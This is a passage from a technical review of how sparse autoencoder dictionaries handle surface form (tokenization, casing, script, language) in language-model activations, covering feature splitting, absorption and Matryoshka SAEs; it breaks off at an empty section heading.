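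The position of the split can greatly change the model's predictions. When "advanced" was split as "ad / vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did for the intact word. When the split was "advance / d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

To find out how assembly works, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of split words that share a piece. For example, "po / or" works well, with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err / or" reaches only 0.48. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. When the pair shared the last piece, copying the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53% of the gap. When the pair shared the first piece, as in "fo / lder" and "fo / od", copying the attention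 output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward network closed 53%. So attention brings information about the first piece to the last position, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

The same two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, within the first 6 to 30% of layers. Before assembly is complete, there is no whole-word activation for an SAE to encode. Afterwards, a successfully assembled word has nearly the same activation as the intact one, so a latent for the word should usually be active on both. When assembly fails, as in "advance / d", a latent for "advanced" that stays inactive may accurately reflect the model's activations.

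Busigin and Pinter could not include words that the tokenizer always splits, such as many names and technical terms, because they needed an intact version of each word for comparison. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) examined such words, and for 23% of them it could not recover the word from the last token's activation in any layer. Some of those words may be present in a form that its method can't read.

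Behavioural evidence is also mixed. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models random tokenizations of English text from 20 benchmarks. Instruction-trained models kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. They recovered the meaning but still registered the form, since both they and their base models treated the odd tokenizations as misspellings. The base models imitated the supposed mistakes and drifted into nonsense, while the instruction-trained models answered fluently.

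Surface form can even improve a model's performance. Splitting text into characters improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%, and grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33%. The models must have kept the token boundaries to benefit from these changes.

The robustness in English doesn't carry over fully to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-trained models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average loss of accuracy relative to the usual tokenization.

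| Model | Random tokenization | One token per character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The losses largely persisted when Ghosh and Jyothi used only tokenizations of almost the same length as the usual one, so longer inputs do not explain them. Unusual tokenizations also affect the models' internal activity. When the researchers used the final activation of each sentence to search for its translation, the search was less accurate with unusual tokenizations. The losses are somewhat smaller in larger models. On one question-answering task, the loss was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

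An SAE that gave identical codes for every tokenization would therefore approximate some models fairly well in English but Llama 3.1 8B poorly across many languages.

### Shared concepts and language-specific outputs

Translation changes much more of a text than its spelling, so it is a demanding test of whether a model separates meaning from form. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages and even in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. These examples show that such latents exist, but not that they are typical.

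*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but is trained to imitate the model's feed-forward computations. In all three languages, latents for smallness and for opposites helped activate latents for largeness. Other latents represented the language and helped select the right word for the answer.

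Anthropic tested this account by changing one part at a time:

- Replacing the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in whichever language the prompt used.
- Replacing the latents for smallness with latents for heat made it give the opposite of "hot".
- Replacing the latents that track the language changed the language of the answer but kept the rest of the computation.

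The first change required six times the latents' natural strength, which suggests that they carry only part of the mechanism. Still, the results fit Anthropic's description of a circuit in which language-invariant parts handle the concept and language-equivariant parts handle the output.

Of the 27 latents in the parts that Anthropic labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three simplified diagrams, which keep the latents that most influence the answer. A latent can therefore be active in all three languages and still matter more in one than another. English also had a privileged role, because the latents for largeness often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents.

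To see how generally languages share latents, Anthropic translated paragraphs on many topics and computed the Jaccard similarity between the sets of latents active anywhere in each version, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and latents near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its latents across languages that a smaller model did.

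Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presented preliminary evidence that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs share more latents than the first ones, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs share fewer than the first ones. This could be because the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. A test on single words or short sentences could therefore underestimate how invariant the latents are in longer texts.

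*The Same but Different*, a study of English and Chinese grammar, similarly found that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages have, and additional components for processes that only one has. The shared circuit appeared even in separate models trained on one language each, so training on both languages together can't be the only cause.

### Latents for particular languages

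A dictionary with shared latents can also have latents that belong to a single language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for these in Llama 3.2 1B. They used SAEs with about two million latents across all layers, and text in 15 languages. For each latent, they calculated the share of each language's tokens on which it was active. They counted a latent as language-specific if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language.

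Only 540 latents qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing the latents for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others. Activating them could shift the model's output into that language. Counting how many were active also identified a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool.

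The 10% requirement selects latents that are active very often, such as a general marker of French text. A latent that responds only to the French word for "dog" would be too rare to qualify, even though it is the kind of duplicate an invariant dictionary is supposed to avoid. The small number of qualifying latents therefore doesn't mean that nearly all latents are independent of language.

The same requirement may explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's results. Andrylie and colleagues found that latents shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while Anthropic found little overlap in early layers. Anthropic counted every active latent, including the many rare ones that respond to particular words. The two studies also used different models and kinds of dictionary.

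### Script from layer to layer

Changing the script of a sentence alters it less than translating it does. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) used 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each written in its native script and in Latin letters. At each layer, the study averaged the activations over a sentence and measured how well the two scripts could be told apart. It used the accuracy of a linear probe, the cosine similarity between the two versions, and the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread within them.

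In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones. Cosine similarity fell with depth, and the Fisher ratio peaked late. A larger Llama model gave similar results. In two Aya Expanse models, similarity and the Fisher ratio again pointed to the later layers, but the probe was accurate at most depths. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute this accuracy to overfitting. These models may instead represent script linearly throughout, with script making up a large part of the activation only near the end.

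Low accuracy in Llama's early layers doesn't mean those layers lack the information. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so any information about the input's script in a later layer must have been present in the earlier ones in some form, even if a linear probe on averaged activations could not find it.

The researchers also tried to change the script of the model's answers by adding, at every layer, a multiple of the average difference between activations for the two scripts while the model was writing. This usually switched the script and largely preserved the content. A direction computed from Hindi and Arabic also turned Russian, Greek and Thai answers into Latin letters. Steering away from Latin letters was less precise and sometimes moved Polish towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic script. The direction therefore seems to represent the difference between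 Latin and non-Latin writing more than any particular alphabet. Because the intervention changed all layers together, it doesn't show the earliest layer at which script and content can be changed separately.

A further experiment traced much of the control over output script to a few attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the activity of five heads from a run in Devanagari, the native script of Hindi, into a run in Latin letters switched the output to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. All five heads were between layers 20 and 30 of 32. Five randomly chosen heads had no such effect. Switching from Devanagari to Latin letters worked on 77% of prompts, and no small group of heads was found to be responsible. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin script is the models' default.

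In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for a short story in Marathi written in Devanagari, and it began one about a small bird in a huge tree. When the same request was written in Latin letters, the model responded in Hindi about making something from five or six ingredients, probably because the Marathi word for "story" looks like the Hindi word for "meat" in that spelling. If a latent for "asks for a story" is meant to describe the model, it should stay inactive on the second version.

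### The depths at which meaning and form separate

Meaning and form are easiest to separate in the middle of a model, after it has assembled words from tokens and before it prepares its output. Busigin and Pinter place the end of assembly within the first third of the layers, depending on the model, and the heads that control script in Llama 3.1 8B begin about two thirds of the way through. These boundaries are rough because they come from different models and measurements.

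Surface form also persists in the middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in later layers. That processing relied partly on a small set of final-layer latents that read the language from information present since the first layers. The middle layers therefore carry the language alongside the content, and an accurate dictionary for them has to represent both, but it can use separate latents for each.

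### Giving surface form its own latents

A compromise is to keep surface information in the dictionary but represent it with separate latents. "DOG" would activate a latent for dogs and another for capitals. The reconstruction would keep the casing, and the dog latent would still work as a dog detector.

However, SAE training penalises active latents, so it can favour one latent for a combination of properties over a separate latent for each property. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent every combination with six latents, one for each colour and shape, so two are active on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active. If both reconstruct the activation equally well and each active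 latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$, the total penalty for each coloured shape is $2\lambda$ with the first dictionary and $\lambda$ with the second. Likewise, if the dictionary has room for them, latents for "dog in capitals" and "dog in small letters" incur a lower penalty than separate latents for the animal and the casing.

Surface properties get mixed into latents for meanings. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and represents each direction as a combination of about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein included components for scientists, famous people, German topics and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included a component for words starting with R. A second decomposition can therefore recover some of the surface information after the first SAE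 is trained, but this one explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

Separate latents for a word and its casing also can't handle every word. Adding a "capitals" direction to the one for "dog" may give something close to "DOG", but adding it to the one for the pronoun "us" shouldn't give "US", the country. Separate latents suit words whose casing changes only their appearance, but words whose meaning changes with casing need latents of their own.

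Some splitting may be harmless. Chanin and colleagues, who studied latents for the first letters of words, consider it unproblematic if a latent for "starts with L" splits into one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l. Both are valid descriptions, and the finer latents may be useful to someone who cares about casing. They worry more about absorption, in which the general latent also fails to activate on particular words that fit its label. Their distinction is sound as long as the user knows about both case-specific latents and can combine them. A user who finds only the lowercase latent, labeled "starts with L", will miss every word that starts with a capital L.

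### No single correct dictionary

Leask and colleagues question whether there is one right way for an SAE to split features, which the debate over casing has so far assumed. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. The Einstein example suggests that many latents can be divided. To test completeness, they inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so they had captured information the smaller dictionary missed. Others duplicated information it already had, and improved the reconstruction only when they replaced the corresponding latents.

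The learned dictionary isn't unique either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of one SAE to those of another and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents in each dictionary, only 30% were shared. Many of the rest had clear interpretations, so they weren't simply noise. The overlap was larger for smaller dictionaries and for ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

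Neither study measured how often splits by casing or script recur across training runs. But their results make it risky to treat a split from one run as a fact about the model, since another run might divide the same activations differently. This weakens the argument that a dictionary with separate latents for "dog" and "DOG" is more faithful. To show that the model treats the two forms differently, a researcher needs evidence from its activations or behaviour, as in the experiments on tokenization and script.

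Some dictionaries are still better than others. The activation is the same whichever SAE is applied to it, so a dictionary that can't reconstruct the casing has lost information that the activation contains. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The same approach works for choosing how invariant the features should be.

### What should be invariant for each use

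A classifier depends on when the latents are active, which depends on the encoder. The readout should give the same result for every form that the user expects to encounter, including forms that someone might choose to evade it. Individual latents can be specific to particular forms if the readout combines them. The user also has to decide whether the classifier should describe the text or the model. On the Marathi request in Latin letters, an inactive "asks for a story" latent describes the model correctly but not the text.

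If a latent is part of a circuit, its encoder and decoder both matter, because the explanation covers what activates the latent and what the latent does. The latent should be invariant to surface form only where the model's computation is. In Anthropic's example, the latents for smallness should be the same in French and Chinese, but the latents that produce "grand" or "大" should differ, since making them invariant would remove the step that explains the answer. Researchers can test a claim of invariance by moving a latent's activity from one form of the prompt to another and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

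When researchers use a latent to intervene on a model, they set its strength themselves, so it doesn't matter which texts would normally activate it. Its decoder direction should have the same intended effect whatever the surface form of the text. A latent that is active only on "DOG" is a poor dog detector, but it could still work well for intervention if adding its direction makes the model write about dogs in whatever casing the text calls for. If the model also switches to capitals, the direction encodes surface form as well as the concept.

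## Why dictionaries split one concept by casing or spelling

An SAE can learn a latent that is active only on "DOG" even if the model represents the word as a dog direction plus a capitals direction. The sparsity penalty favors such a latent.

### The cost of "DOG"

Suppose the model's activation is $c$ on "dog" and $c + u$ on "DOG", where $c$ and $u$ are orthogonal unit vectors that represent dogs and capitals. This model separates meaning from casing perfectly. A factored dictionary has one latent for $c$ and one for $u$. A split dictionary has a "dog" latent with direction $c$ and a "DOG" latent with direction $(c+u)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the length at one. The length is fixed because an SAE could otherwise avoid the L1 penalty by pairing tiny latent values with very long directions.

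Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but at different costs:

| Word | Activation | Factored: active latents | Factored: L1 | Split: active latents | Split: L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DOG | $c + u$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

Each time "DOG" appears, the split dictionary uses one fewer active latent, which lowers the L1 norm by about 0.59. Reconstruction is equally good, so the split dictionary has a lower training loss. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but using one fewer latent frees one of its $K$ places for something else.

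The saving depends on the "dog" latent being inactive on "DOG". If its encoder reads the direction $c$, its value is 1 on both words and nothing is gained. If the encoder reads $c - u$ instead, the capitals cancel the dog:

$$(c-u)\cdot c = 1, \qquad (c-u)\cdot(c+u) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The latent's decoder direction is still $c$, so a researcher who looked only at the decoder would see a dog direction and miss the gap. The "DOG" latent has to be active on $c+u$ but not on "dog" or "CAT", each of which shares one of its two directions. An encoder with weights $\sqrt{2}(c+u)$ and bias $-\sqrt{2}$ outputs $\sqrt{2}$ on "DOG" and 0 on the other two, so an ordinary SAE encoder can produce the split exactly.

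For $n$ words in two casings, the split dictionary needs $2n$ latents and the factored one needs $n + 1$, because lower case is the absence of $u$. In a dictionary of fixed size, a latent for "DOG" takes the place of a latent for something else. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the dictionary lacks a latent for some concept of strength 1. Adding one would remove a squared error of 1 and add a penalty of 0.1, a gain of about 0.9 each time the concept appears. A latent for "DOG" gains only about 0.059 each time "DOG" appears, so "DOG" must be roughly fifteen times as common as the missing concept for its latent to be the better use of the space. Word frequencies differ by much more than that, so we should expect common words to split first and wider dictionaries to split more words.

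The calculation assumes that all words share one capitals direction. Misspellings may be less regular, since the difference between "dog" and "dgo" could have nothing in common with the difference between "cat" and "cta". If each word has its own difference direction, a factored dictionary needs $2n$ latents, as many as a split one, so splitting lowers the penalty without requiring more latents. Irregular spellings should therefore split more readily than casing. Script is probably closer to casing, since Gurgurov and colleagues found a direction for Latin writing that worked across several languages.

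### Early signs of splitting by form

The smallest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with 512 latents, looks partly factored because it has one latent for text in capitals and another for title case. In the next larger dictionary, base64 had one latent for letters, one for digits and one that was active on strings that decode to readable text.

The letter and digit latents promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into one token. An "8" followed by a "9" would have appeared as "89", so a single-digit token is a sign that the next token isn't a digit. This split by surface form therefore matches a real difference in the model's predictions.

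They took such splits as a sign that the model has many fine-grained features, which a small dictionary summarizes. Wide dictionaries in the same study had hundreds of latents for "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical prose and physics writing. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Demian Till suggested instead that the model might have one direction for "the" and one for each context, and that the L1 penalty made the SAE learn their combinations. These combinations could also use up latents that rarer concepts need.

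Both accounts predict more splitting in wider dictionaries, so counting splits can't distinguish them. A better test needs a property whose correct value is known for every input.

### The first-letter experiment

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a word's first letter as their test case. They took tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space, and put each into a prompt with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". Gemma 2 2B usually completes these prompts correctly. They recorded the activation at the word whose letter was asked for, trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, and tested the probes on the remaining 20%. Each word's spelling determines the correct answer, and the probe provides a direction along which the model represents the letter.

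Chanin and colleagues applied the probes and SAEs to the same activations. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, the researchers chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe and scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of words activating the latent that start with the letter, and recall is the share of words starting with the letter that activate the latent.

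No SAE matched the probes. The kind of error depended on L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In SAEs with low L0, the chosen latents were seldom active on words with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one. In SAEs with high L0, they missed fewer words with the right first letter but were active on more with the wrong one. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and a rare letter such as z had its highest score in the sparsest SAEs.

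#### Splitting by case

Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing to find out whether a letter was spread over several latents. This method selects the $k$ latents most useful for a task and trains a linear probe on those alone. They increased $k$ from 1 to 15 and counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

In one SAE at the first layer, adding a second latent raised the score for L by around 0.08, and each one after that added less than 0.01. One of the two was active on words starting with lowercase l, and the other on words starting with capital L. The letter N showed no such jump. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, as the calculation for "DOG" would predict.

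#### The missing word "short"

Other errors were unrelated to case. In a layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, one latent appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on " short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

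Chanin and colleagues then ablated each latent in turn, setting it to zero, and measured how far this lowered the model's score for S relative to the average of the other letters. The effect was above 6 for the "short" latent and well below 0.5 for every other latent. When they removed the probe direction from the "short" latent before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depended on the "starts with S" component inside a latent that people would label "short".

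They called this phenomenon feature absorption. The "short" latent also activates on "SHORT", so it covers two casings of the word while also absorbing information about the first letter. Knowing whether a latent is invariant to one surface change therefore tells us little about what else it has absorbed.

#### Measuring absorption

The absorption rate for a letter is calculated in four steps:

1. Find the latents among which the letter is split, using k-sparse probing.
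2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are inactive. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these words.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

The rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Step 1 keeps a clean case split from being treated as absorption, because a word starting with a capital L isn't counted as missed if the latent for capital L is active.

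Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption increased with width and sparsity and had no clear pattern across layers. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 0.35 in the worst of these SAEs.

These rates are probably too low. The method misses cases where several latents absorb a letter together or where the main latent is weakened but still active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating a latent at the original word changes little. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results.

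#### Benign splits and absorption

After a clean case split, a user can find both latents by looking for ones similar to the probe. Absorption instead scatters exceptions among latents for individual words. A user can't tell from the label "starts with S" that "short" is an exception, and a complete list of exceptions could be very long. Barez and colleagues therefore think absorption makes a latent an unreliable detector. They think splitting, however, can even improve a dictionary, for example by replacing one latent for every sense of "bank" with separate latents for investment banks and river banks.

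*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formally distinguishes splitting from absorption. In its model of splitting, several latents replace one latent with direction $d$ and value $z$, all keeping the direction $d$ and dividing the inputs among themselves. In its model of absorption, a general and a specific concept have different directions, and a single latent with a new, combined direction replaces their separate latents on inputs where both concepts occur. Neither change affects the contribution to the reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't reveal either one.

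By this definition, the "DOG" latent in the calculation is a case of absorption, since its direction combines $c$ and $u$. Someone comparing the labels "dog" and "DOG" might take it for a harmless split.

Chanin and colleagues studied a general concept that was a surface property, a word's first letter, and found that latents for particular words absorbed it. A dog detector fails in the reverse case, when latents for particular written forms absorb the concept of the animal. The incentive is the same, because "DOG" implies "dog" just as "short" implies "starts with S". The absorption rates they measured don't carry over, though, because they depend on how common and how strong each concept is.

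### Toy models with known features

In a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with the latents. Researchers avoid this problem in toy models by generating activations from directions they have chosen.

#### When one feature implies another

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. The researchers then made feature 1, the child, occur only together with feature 0, its parent. The parent latent became inactive whenever the child was present, and the child latent's direction became the sum of the two feature directions. The independent features were unaffected. Co-occurrence and a sparsity penalty were therefore enough to cause absorption, even without superposition.

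A proof in the same paper covers every degree of absorption. Let $f_1$ be the parent, $f_2$ the child and $\delta$ a number from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent's encoder reads $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the child latent's decoder direction is $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present, the latents have the values $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

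which is exact for every $\delta$. If the two features occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected L1 norm is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$. It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so training favours full absorption. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. With a fixed length, the cost when both features are present is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls throughout, from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$.

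The numbers in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post by the same group, match this closely. The table gives the latent values on inputs that contain both features:

| Setting | Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child implies parent, fixed strengths | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
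| Parent's strength varies | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
| Parent's strength varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Parent present in 95% of child's occurrences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Same, with four times the L1 penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |

The first row shows the value $\sqrt{2}$ from the calculation for "DOG". In the next three rows, the parent's strength varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single combined latent can't follow this variation, so the parent latent supplies a small correction and drops to zero when the parent is weak. The post calls this partial absorption. This matters for monitoring because a user who sets an activation threshold could treat a value of 0.10 or 0.20 as inactive. The last two rows show that the child need not always imply the parent, and that a stronger penalty can make a weakened latent inactive.

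Absorption also appeared in a toy model with a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active across a batch and has no L1 penalty. Merging two features frees a latent that can reduce reconstruction error elsewhere.

#### When features are independent

Most words in capitals have nothing to do with dogs, so a closer model of casing has two independent choices, one of word and one of form. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) studied a case like this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Each input combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, and all four combinations were equally common.

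The SAEs learned the combinations. Changing the learning rate or the penalty didn't reliably prevent this, and neither did letting 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. Till's proposed extra penalty on similar decoder directions didn't help either.

With two features in each set, there are four features and four combinations, so giving each combination its own feature requires no extra width. For two sets of $n$ features, there are $2n$ features but $n^2$ combinations, and Anders and colleagues expect an SAE to recover the true features when $n$ is large. With casing, the number of combinations is only a small multiple of the number of words, because a vocabulary may have thousands of words but each has only a few common casings. Combining casing with a concept therefore takes relatively few extra features.

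Spare latents encourage the same thing. In *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post on absorption, an SAE with eight latents and only four independent features to learn formed a latent for the combination of two features, as well as a separate latent for each of the two.

#### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, because the "dog" latent must read $c - u$ but write $c$. A tied SAE uses the same direction for both, so a latent that writes $c$ also reads $c$ and has the value 1 on "DOG" too. In the toy models, tied weights removed absorption even in superposition, although reconstruction was no longer perfect in that case.

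Tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to mix features, and *Broken Latents* offers an explanation. The earlier toy SAEs had a latent for every feature, but a language model probably has more features than any practical dictionary has latents. When the researchers used five latents for twenty features, some features had no latent. Two of the features with latents always occurred with one of these, and both latents took on part of its direction.

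A comment under the post describes a real dictionary that partly separates form from meaning. It has latents for the days of the week, and another that depends on whether the token includes a leading space, as in " Monday". When the space latent and a day latent are both active, each is about half as strong as the day latent alone. SAEs trained on language models can therefore give a surface property its own latent, even though the training loss often favours a combined latent.

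### Training dictionaries in nested groups

The most widely tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and requires several initial groups of them to reconstruct the activation on their own. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

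$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2.$$

For their largest experiment, the group sizes $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the smallest group in the nested loss contains the "dog" latent but neither a capitals latent nor a "DOG" latent. If the "dog" latent is active on "DOG", the group reconstructs $c$ but not $u$, for a squared error of 1. If it's inactive, the group reconstructs neither direction and the error is 2. The gap therefore adds 1 to the loss for every group that lacks the "DOG" latent, whereas with $\lambda = 0.1$ it would lower the loss by only about 0.059. This protection depends on the order of the latents. If the "dog" and "DOG" latents are both in the smallest group, the nested loss does nothing to keep them from splitting.

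In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a female-names latent with no such gaps.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with several other types. These are the results against BatchTopK at an average of 40 active latents:

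| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The fall from three latents to one suggests that nesting reduces splits as well as absorption, but the first-letter task doesn't show how many of the removed splits were based on casing.

The absorption rates come from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes to the probe direction. It doesn't use ablation, so the figure of 0.49 is not directly comparable with the 0.35 from Chanin and colleagues' experiment.

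#### What nesting doesn't solve

Nesting causes a different distortion. If a small group has only one latent for "dog" and "DOG", with the same value on both, the direction with the lowest average error is $c + pu$, where $p$ is the share of mentions in capitals, so the dog latent includes a little of the capitals direction $u$. *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls this hedging and finds that Matryoshka SAEs have more of it. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two can partly offset each other. Giving the smaller groups less weight, with a multiplier of about 0.75 between levels, reduced splitting and improved sparse probing compared with both an ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka version.

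Tests on artificial data support the general approach. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared five types of SAE on activations built from known features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, though they reconstructed the activations poorly. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that SAEs will learn the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

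Small differences between Matryoshka designs are also hard to measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants three times each and found that only seven of 34 scores could be used to distinguish the variants with confidence. The audit left out the absorption score, so it is uncertain how noisy that score is, but random variation is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.49 to 0.05.

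Matching Pursuit SAEs, which *Tree SAE* (2026) reviews, address absorption by looking for child features orthogonal to their parents. They recovered a toy hierarchy with correlated features that Matryoshka SAEs couldn't fully reconstruct. *Tree SAE* notes that earlier hierarchical methods don't identify which latent is the parent of which, so a user who finds "DOG" still has to search for "dog". *C$^{2}$R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as the same geometric problem, in which part of a concept's direction leaks into other latents. It adds a training penalty for spreading one concept over redundant latents.

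Some popular dictionaries already use nested training. Gemma Scope 2, the public SAEs for Gemma 3, combines JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features*.

### Interpreting a casing split

The calculation assumed a model that represents dogs and capitalization completely separately, yet the training loss still favoured a latent for "DOG". Finding a "DOG" latent in a dictionary is therefore not evidence for or against the model having two concepts of a dog. The model probably needs separate directions for "us" and "US", and Chanin suggests that even "is letter L" might be represented as "is capital L or is lowercase L". In that case, two latents would describe the model better than one.

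The cosine similarity between the two latents' decoder directions suggests how the model represents casing. If the model adds a capitals direction $u$ as strong as the dog direction $c$, the decoder directions are $c$ and $(c+u)/\sqrt{2}$, and their cosine similarity is about 0.71. The similarity is near zero if the model uses unrelated directions for the two words. If other words share the capitals direction, the difference between the activations for "DOG" and "dog" should be nearly parallel to the difference between those for "CAT" and "cat". Researchers can check this without an SAE, as long as they compare the words after the model has assembled them from their tokens.

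A linear probe trained only on lowercase text and tested on capitals can help show whether the model has a single dog direction. If the activations for the two casings are $c$ and $c+u$, the probe should work on both, but if they lie along unrelated directions, it should fail on "DOG". A probe trained on both casings is less informative because it could succeed by adding together two unrelated directions.

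## Testing with the same sentence in two written forms

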